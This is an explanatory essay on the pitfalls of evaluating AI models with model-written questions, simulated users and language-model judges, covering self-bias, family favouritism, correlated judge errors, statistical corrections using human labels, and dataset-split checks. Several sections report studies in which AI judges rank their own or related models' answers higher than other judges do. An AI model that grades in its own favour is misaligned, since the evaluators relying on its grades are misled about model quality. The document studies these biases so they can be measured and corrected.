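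Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, topic for 18% and 11%, and style for 15% and 9%. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and gets 120 of the answers wrong, close to the average error rate that Yuan and colleagues found. If it repeats 90 of those mistakes when it takes the test, it gains 90 undeserved marks. A model that answers those 90 questions correctly loses the marks, and another model that makes the same mistakes gains them. The translation tests had no answer key, so wrong keys can't explain the bias that Xu and colleagues found.

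The remedy, also called Silencer, uses several models to write the tests. They pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions, and review each other's answers before choosing an answer key. The evaluator then combines the resulting tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the combined results. Averaged over three tasks and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

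Most of that gain seems to come from the mixing. In mathematics with BenchMaker, the changes to topics, wording and keys together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the tests in equal parts lowered it to 0.022, and weighting them lowered it further to 0.014. This is largely dilution, since a model that writes a seventh of the questions can favour itself on only a seventh of them. An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit by having several models write equal shares of the test.

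### Topics that no model writes about

Suppose several models write a test for a shop's support assistants, and none of the models includes questions about circuit boards that arrive cracked. These questions make up 10% of what customers ask. Each assistant correctly answers 40% of them and 90% of all other questions. Each will therefore score 90% on the test, but its accuracy in use will be 85%.

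Neither measure of self-bias would reveal this. The missing topic changes no model's rank on any test, so Xu and colleagues' formula gives a bias of zero. Yuan and colleagues' formula includes a human test, but it divides a model's score on each test by the reference models' average. If every model scores 90% on the model-written test and 85% on the human one, the ratio is 1 on both, and the bias is zero. A high correlation between the two sets of scores wouldn't reveal the gap either.

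Pooling topics helps if at least one model includes the cracked boards, but the weighting may then reduce this benefit. If one model's test covers a topic that the others neglect, and the assistants differ on that topic, the test's results will agree less with the mixture, so it will get less weight.

Researchers disagree about how often different models miss the same things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that an embedding model rates any two answers to the same prompt as similar. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original data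 passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but neither paper has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, while the rest ranged from pickpockets to glaciers. A topic that models rarely raise may therefore turn up if the evaluator has a model write enough questions. They also found that changing the prompt made the answers more diverse.

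Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real users with simulated ones in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots based on Llama models, then had GPT-4o play each person, using a profile of that person's background and views. The simulated users often brought up general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the real people raised abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, UK immigration, and events that happened after GPT-4o's training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models avoid starting conversations on sensitive subjects. If so, other developers' models could well avoid the same subjects.

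Yet the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real people. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences, choosing a person's favourite chatbot 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An evaluator who checked only the overall ranking would not have noticed that the test left out some of the most contentious subjects.

A smaller study found a similar gap in questions about a university faculty. Kucia (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from the faculty's documents with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, against 15.7 for the model's, and some covered topics that the model's did not. The students' questions drew on 53 sources and the model's drew on 165, though we would expect a set almost six times as large to reach more sources anyway.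 Search systems that did well on the model's questions did substantially worse on the students' questions.

### Model-written questions tend to be easier

Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous items from the questions GPT-4 Turbo had written, then tested five models on the remaining questions and on the original human-written ones. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and a word-overlap score for DROP, both in per cent.

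| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, human | DROP, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions. The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o moved from last to first. The human CondaQA scores are consistent with a set of 116 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points, so some of the reordering may be chance. GPT-4 Turbo didn't gain more than the others on the questions it wrote. The table mostly shows a general rise in scores, which measures of self-bias would not detect.

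Reviewing the questions for quality wouldn't have caught it either. In a blind comparison, researchers often preferred the model-written items to the human-written ones because the model-written items followed the guidelines more closely. Cleaner answers may also explain part of the difference in scores, since Gill and colleagues kept only the model-written questions on which at least two of three people agreed.

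Other comparisons favour model-written tests more, but they measure how well the scores correlate, not how high they are. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reports a correlation of 0.953 between models' scores on BenchMaker's tests and on human-written ones. When Yuan and colleagues ran BenchMaker with their seven writers, the average correlations were between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the task. The choice of writer probably explains some of the difference. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found a correlation of 0.743 for questions based on documents, and suggests that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini may have done worse as writers because their questions were long and too easy.

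### Simulated users

Testing an assistant in conversation requires a user, and evaluators often have a model play that role. This model writes new input at every turn, so its tendencies affect the whole conversation.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. They had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most accommodating one. The human participants were often terse and sometimes annoyed, and gave details only when they had to. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote short messages in 1% of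 its turns, compared with 29% for people. Instructing a model to behave more like the human participants made some of its habits more like theirs but made the overall match worse.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench on which the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers. Its average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%, but the results for groups of tasks differed more. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the difference within these groups is luck, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each. The match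 also depended on the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The differences were larger in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of symptoms, and most of them consulted one of three language models from 2024. Those who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. Simulated patients who consulted the same models named one 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. In about half of a sample of 30 conversations, people left important information out of their first message.

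Better simulators can narrow the gap. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users given detailed profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 in maths tutoring and document writing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) took assistants trained with one simulator and tested them with others, which reproduced the weaknesses that appeared with real users. It is therefore worth testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training.

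Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The human trials would show whether an agent copes with the way people talk, but they wouldn't reveal topics missing from the test, because the participants play customers whose goals the test has already fixed. To find missing topics, an evaluator needs questions that people chose to ask, such as a random sample of real requests.

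## Letting a model grade the answers

Even a random sample of real requests gives a misleading score if the grader marks wrong answers as right. Open-ended answers can't simply be checked against a key, and people take a long time to read them all, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found 134 studies that did this for medical tasks alone.

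A failure lowers the score only if the selecting model picks the input that causes it and the judge marks the answer as wrong. Suppose a representative test of a shop's support assistant would contain 40 wrong answers about cracked circuit boards. If the selecting model picks half of the questions that cause them, and the judge marks half of the resulting answers as wrong, the evaluator will count only 10 of the 40 failures.

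Multiplying the two rates assumes that the judge would do equally well on the failures that selection left out. That is doubtful when the same model selects the questions and grades the answers. In the extreme case, it selects exactly the 20 questions whose answers it can recognise as wrong. The evaluator then counts 20 failures, and people who check the grades find no mistakes, because the 20 wrong answers that the model would have marked correct aren't in the test.

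### How a judge's mistakes change scores and rankings

Two rates describe a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. If the tested model's real failure rate is θ, the judge will report

FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ

A grader with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10% reports a failure rate of 14% for an assistant that fails on 10% of requests and 22% for one that fails on 30%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but the better assistant still has the lower reported rate.

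The order can change if the judge's rates differ between tested models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that it can even reverse. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80. Model A is right on those 80 and on 5 others, while model B is right on those 80 and on 15 others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Model A therefore scores 95% although its true accuracy is 85%, and model B scores 85% although its true accuracy is 95%.

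Real models are less neatly ordered. Still, the ranking of the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard changed a lot when Dorner and colleagues graded them using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU's questions right.

A judge model can agree with human graders at a high rate and still get models' scores and ranking wrong. If its grades are correct a fraction r of the time, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further information, an evaluator can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, judges agreed with experts 85% of the time, which puts this threshold at 30 points. This is the worst case, because false alarms and missed failures usually cancel in part.

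A judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, which is one reason its acceptance rates differ between models. Goel and colleagues had models mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the graded models was between 0.35 and 0.65 for the nine judges, and tended to be weaker for larger judges.

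### Judges that favour their own and related models

To measure self-preference, an evaluator can keep an answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model had written which. The bias of a model is

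average rank its answer gets from the other seven judges − rank it gives the answer itself

so a positive number means that it favours its own answers. The table also shows how often each model ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Average rank, all judges | Bias in places | Competitors ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
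| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The last column is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges mostly ranked that answer first too. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, though still higher than the other judges did.

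The average ranks include each model's grading of itself. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol's average would change from 4.30 to about 4.67 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 4.39 to about 4.47, so the two would swap places. OpenAI's models, which had the largest biases here, are also the most common judges in the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, although those studies used earlier versions.

Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Without the five grading criteria, it was 1.26. The judges therefore seem to respond to something in the answers themselves. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't know whether a model ranked its own answer more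 or less accurately than the other judges did.

Judges can also favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers from four families of open models, and no judge graded its own answers. The better way to measure this bias is to take one family's answers and compare their results under judges from that family and from others. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons under a Yi judge and 42.1% under the others, counting ties as half, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families did better under their own judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adding human verdicts on 248 comparisons to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Checking whether a judge supports its own family's answers more than other families' answers is misleading, because the result also depends on the quality of the answers. That method made Qwen look strongly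 biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

Comparing a judge with other biased judges overstates the favouritism somewhat, as it does in Xu and colleagues' measure of self-bias. If all judges are equally biased, the overstatement accounts for an eighth of the bias Ansari and colleagues measured and a quarter of the lift Awuni and colleagues measured.

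Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. A judge assigned about twice the probability to each token, or piece of a word, when the answer came from its own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since text that is predictable to a judge may also be better by its standards.

Other studies have mixed results. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* also compares judges on the same family's answers.

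In this 2026 paper, Gemma judges favoured their own family by 3.8 points and Llama judges by 2.6, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on Qwen's answers than the other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in any of the three families it checked, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern among its judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the multimodal models it tested, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

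The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it grades everything strictly. *CAREBench* compares failure rates, which also depend on strictness. Strictness can't explain the result in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, which puts every judge's scores on a common scale. An evaluator therefore can't assume the size or even the direction of a new judge's bias, but can compare several judges on the same answers without human labels.

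Judges can also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to model family. Awuni and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, and in 55.4% of comparisons the judge picked a different winner when the two answers swapped positions. They counted these reversals as ties so that a fixed preference for the first position wouldn't help either model.

### Panels of judges

If several models vote, each one's bias toward its own answers has less effect on the result. In a panel of eight, a model casts only one of the eight votes on its own answers. Voting does much less to reduce mistakes that the judges share.

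Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much less, using nine models from seven families. The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item. MNLI and SNLI consist of sentence pairs, and AlphaNLI items require choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. The majority label counted as the correct answer.

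Kohli calculated φ, the error correlation, for every pair of judges and put the average into a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. For k judges,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is 0, nine judges provide nine votes, and if φ is 1, they provide one. On MNLI the average φ was 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

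Kohli measured how much accuracy is lost because the judges' mistakes are not independent, by simulating judges that made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates, but independently of each other. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the simulated judges' majority vote with that of the real judges' majority vote. It includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

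| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Independent panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 95.5 |

On the three datasets with 100 labels per item, the panel fell about 8 to 22 points short of independent voting. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better elsewhere, but an evaluator needs human labels to identify that judge.

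Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were right on only 290 (90.9%). Independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. If people reviewed the 681 items on which at least one judge disagreed, they would catch about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes but miss the 29 items on which all nine judges made the same mistake.

People aren't fully independent on these items either. Using the same formula, Kohli estimated 5.79 effective votes for human annotators on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. These figures come from drawing ten labels at random for each item, so the maximum is ten, not nine. The draws for any one item are independent, so the whole shortfall comes from some items dividing people more than others. Ambiguous items must account for part of the models' shortfall too.

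Difficult items don't account for most of the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The simulation also allowed for how much people disagreed about each item. Jo and colleagues pointed out that when difficulty is estimated from models' own answers, weaknesses the models share are counted as difficulty. Using human disagreement avoids this problem, but it is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the simulation sorted items into just three levels.

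Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The average φ was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the number, to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as weighting each judge by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. One method that used the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

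### Different kinds of judge with the same mistakes

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two classifiers that return probabilities instead of text. They compared each with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 grading decisions from seven benchmarks with human labels. The material included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, and all judges received the same criteria.

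The finding that language models repeated 96% of Jev's confident errors comes from a small part of this data. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these, and 242 repeated Jev's answer. The 50% expected by chance accounts for how often each language model gives that wrong rating on other answers with the same criterion and human label. Across all of Jev's errors, agreement with Jev exceeded chance by a smaller margin, but still by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets. This excess persisted when the language models used more reasoning and when larger models from the same companies replaced them.

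The cause is less clear. The judges may have learned similar habits from similar training data, read the criteria too literally, or been reluctant to give top marks. On one set of essays, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% of the ratings from Jev or any of the three language models. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case a person who saw only those criteria might make the same apparent errors. Some labels are also doubtful, since the human raters disagreed with each other in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data can't separate these explanations. They suggest giving the same criteria to untrained readers, or giving the judges example essays for each level.

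The overlap limits what a second judge can add. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which Jev graded everything and passed its least confident decisions to a language model. When that model was one of the three smaller ones, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. Its main benefit was lower cost.

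### Correcting the grades with human labels

An evaluator can have people grade a small random sample of the answers and use it to estimate the judge's error rates. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the real failure rate:

θ = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the judge that reports 14%, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10%, this gives 0.04/0.40, or 10%. But 200 human grades would include only about 20 failures, so the estimated TPR could easily be 40% or 60%, which would make the corrected failure rate 13.3% or 8%. Reusing the TPR and FPR from another tested model doesn't solve this, because a judge may be more lenient with models that resemble it.

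Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates. It takes the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge on the small sample:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200, it flags 13% while people flag 11%, so the corrected estimate is 14 + (11 − 13) = 12%. The AIPW correction for short benchmarks works the same way, but uses predictions from earlier models instead of a judge's grades. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A poor judge can make it noisier than an estimate from the human grades alone, but a refined version prevents this by giving the judge less weight.

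In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias in exchange for less noise by using constrained maximum likelihood.

1. Use the human-labelled sample to set a plausible range for the judge's TPR and another for its FPR. If the judge recognised 10 of 20 failures, the range for the TPR is about 38% to 62%.
2. Find the failure rate, TPR and FPR that make all the observed grades most probable, without letting the last two leave their ranges.

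The ranges narrow as people label more answers. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that also combine human and judge grades but don't use such ranges. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

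If the limits are wrong, the bias can remain even with more data. Shen and colleagues proved this for the simpler case where the evaluator fixes the judge's rates at exact values. In that case, more data reduces only the noise, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. Errors in the assumed FPR matter most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10%, such an error shifts the result nine times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

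### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no better than the tested model, its grades can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. No number of additional judge grades can improve on this. The theorem assumes that:

- every answer is either right or wrong, and so is every grade;
- people label a simple random sample of the answers;
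- the estimate is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's accuracy varies with the question;
- the judge's grades are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are.

The proof rests on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones. The judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

and under the last assumption, ρ² can't exceed one half. Suppose the tested model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes in grading. At best, it flags all 100 failures along with 100 right answers, so half of its flags are false. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 200 human labels are worth at most 360. The judge with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 10% does much worse. For an assistant that fails on 10% of requests, ρ² is 0.12, so 200 labels are worth at most 227.

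In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little, but the multiplier stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

A judge can save more when grading is much easier than answering. If it makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four. Evaluators of the newest models often can't count on this, because the tested model may be better than any available judge. Shen and colleagues tested under more favourable conditions, for example using Llama 3.3 70B to judge answers from Alpaca 7B. Their estimates are also slightly biased, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

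All these corrections treat the human grades as correct, so a plausible mistake that also fools the human graders stays hidden. They also correct only the overall failure rate. If a kind of failure occurs in 0.5% of answers, a sample of 200 will contain one example on average, so the corrected rate can be accurate while nobody notices that the judge misses that kind. Human grades also can't make up for inputs that selection left out. Of the 40 wrong answers about cracked boards, a perfect correction would raise the number counted from 10 to only 20, because the other 20 never entered the test.

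## Checking a finished test for shared blind spots

Suppose a team has used one model to pick 1,000 photographs of circuit boards from a pool of 10,000. People have labelled the 1,000, and the model being tested got 200 wrong. Before reporting a 20% error rate on unusual boards, the team wants to know whether the test leaves out boards on which both models fail. It can run four checks, ordered so that earlier results guide later ones.

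### Selecting again with another model

The team first repeats the selection with a model from another family, preferably one trained on different data and with a different objective. The pool, the selection rule and the number of photographs stay the same.

The team then counts the photographs that appear in both tests. Two random selections of 1,000 from 10,000 would share about 100. If the two models' selections share 900, the second test is almost a copy of the first, and similar scores on the two mean little. But the selections can also differ a lot. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how unusual molecules were under four different descriptions and found an average rank correlation of only 0.32 between two descriptions. If two models' scores for the photographs were correlated that weakly and roughly bell-shaped, the two tests would share about 230 photographs,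 and the team would have to label the other 770 in the second test.

The next step is to compare the tested model's error rates on the two tests. With 1,000 photographs in each test and error rates near 20%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a gap of two or three points may well be chance. If the model gets 30% of the second test wrong, the first test left out many difficult boards. The errors that appear only in the second test will show what kind of boards were missing.

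If the team is comparing several models, it should also check whether they stay in the same order. Kendall's tau measures this:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five models form ten pairs, so if two pairs change order, Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A ranking can be trustworthy even when the scores behind it aren't, because scores can fall while the order hardly changes. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compares methods for choosing which molecules to test in the laboratory. On a set of HIV data, a harder split lowered a random forest's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.832, but τ between the two rankings was 0.964, which is what one swapped pair among 11 methods would give. The opposite pattern, with similar scores but a different order, suggests that the test favours or penalises models that resemble the one used to select it, a particular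 risk when the selection depends on errors.

Two tests can agree on both scores and ranking even if the models used to select their examples share a blind spot. If neither model encoded any information about cracks, each test would contain cracked boards at about the same rate as the pool, so the tests would agree and could both understate the failures in use.

### Finding out what the selection varied

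The second check needs no new labels. The team trains simple classifiers on human-readable features to tell the selected items from the rest of the pool.

The method comes from research on detecting which texts a language model was trained on. A benchmark for this task contains some texts from the training data and some from outside it. If the two groups also differ in topic or date, a detector can score well just by recognising that difference. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) demonstrated this in *WILDTRACE* with a group of programming tasks and a group of general questions, neither of which was in the training data. A detector that used only the probability the model assigned to each text still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.908.

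To show that their benchmark didn't have this flaw, Zhang and colleagues ran nine "blind baselines", classifiers that use the texts but not the model under study. They combined three ways of turning text into numbers (word counts, word counts weighted toward distinctive words, and learned word embeddings) with three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks). For each kind of task, they had 250 texts from the training data and 250 from outside it. They trained on 400 texts, tested on the other 100, and repeated this with ten random splits. The best of the nine classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.52 or 0.53, depending on the training stage. Even this excess over 0.5 probably comes from picking the best of nine, because the individual averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

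The goal for that benchmark was an AUROC near 0.5. A shifted test set is supposed to differ from the rest of the pool, so a high AUROC isn't a fault here, but it's useful to know which features produce it. Suppose a model has selected 1,000 customer questions from 10,000. If a logistic regression on word counts separates them from the others with an AUROC of 0.95, and its largest weights are on "refund" and "invoice", the test is mostly about payments. If question length alone gives an AUROC of 0.9, some of the fall in accuracy may come from length, and the evaluator should compare questions of similar length. For photographs, readable features include brightness, camera, date and the customer's written description.

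An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The selection may be close to random, or it may vary something that simple features don't capture. To check for the second possibility, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model as a detector on one kind of task at a time and tested it on the others. The average AUROC was 0.498, so the language model's probabilities didn't separate the two groups either. An evaluator can run a similar check on a selected test by training a classifier on embeddings from an unrelated encoder.

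This check can't show what the test should have varied. If "cracked" is equally common in the descriptions of selected and unselected boards, the classifier gives the word no weight, and the team will notice this only if it looks for that word. It is therefore worth listing the properties that matter in use and comparing how often each one occurs in the test and in the rest of the pool.

### Comparing with splits that no trained model made

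The team can also hold out data by a rule that doesn't depend on a trained model. For example, it could test on boards from a manufacturer absent from the training data. Chemists have a lot of experience with such splits, because they want models to predict the properties of molecules that nobody has tested.

Their usual rule splits molecules by scaffold, meaning a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains. All molecules with the same scaffold go to the same side of the split. But benzene and pyridine, two very common rings, count as different scaffolds even though they differ in only one ring atom, so two nearly identical molecules can end up on opposite sides.

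Other rules use Morgan fingerprints, lists of zeros and ones that record which small groups of neighbouring atoms a molecule contains. Fingerprints are designed by hand rather than learned, but evaluators use them much as they use learned embeddings. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of groups they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to split on fingerprints. Butina clustering groups molecules whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A UMAP split first reduces each fingerprint to a few numbers, usually two, in a way that tends to keep similar molecules close together, and then clusters those.

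*UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2025) compared these splits on 33,118 molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on 60 lines of cancer cells, with one dataset per cell line. The models predicted how strongly each molecule slows the cells' growth. The hit rate is the share of a model's top 100 molecules that were potent. The table shows how similar the average test molecule was to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and the hit rate of one of the models, Transformer-CNN. Its hit rate on the UMAP split comes from testing on the three smallest clusters, which leaves the most data for training.

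| Split | Similarity to nearest training molecule | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 67.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Butina | 0.417 | 43.6% |
| UMAP | 0.375 | 33.3% |

The scaffold split was barely harder than the random one. The choice of split also changed which model performed best. Random forests had the highest median hit rate on the random and Butina splits, but a neural network called GEM had the highest on the UMAP split. On one cell line, the random forest's hit rate fell from 97% with the random split to 43% with the UMAP split, while GEM's fell from 94% to 67%.

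Guo and colleagues conclude that scaffold splits overstate performance and that GEM is the better model for real screening. The second conclusion is less certain because the random forest takes a Morgan fingerprint as input, while GEM takes a graph of the atoms. The UMAP split holds out regions of fingerprint space, so it may be especially hard for models that use fingerprints. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Butina split also uses fingerprints and the random forest still did best on it. GEM was also pretrained on 20 million other molecules, some of which may have resembled those in the held-out clusters.

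Pat Walters, a computational chemist, agrees that scaffold splits are too easy but prefers Butina splits. In *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024), he objects that UMAP's two numbers capture only part of the similarity between molecules, and that its clusters differ a lot in size, which could make the scores more variable. The seven clusters in the cancer data ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules. Walters found that test set sizes varied less with more than 35 clusters. In a comment on his post, a developer of the UMAP split replied that UMAP had produced better clusters than Butina on all 60 datasets. The developer added that the hit rate in unpublished laboratory tests on two other cell lines was lower than on the UMAP split. If that result holds up, even the UMAP split, the hardest of the four, overestimated how well the models would do in the laboratory.

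These splits may not be hard on other data. In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) measured the average similarity between all training and all test molecules in eight datasets. In three of them, neither scaffold nor UMAP splits significantly lowered this average compared with random splits. They recommend always reporting it, because judging a split by how badly models do on it is circular, since a model that generalised perfectly would make every split look easy.

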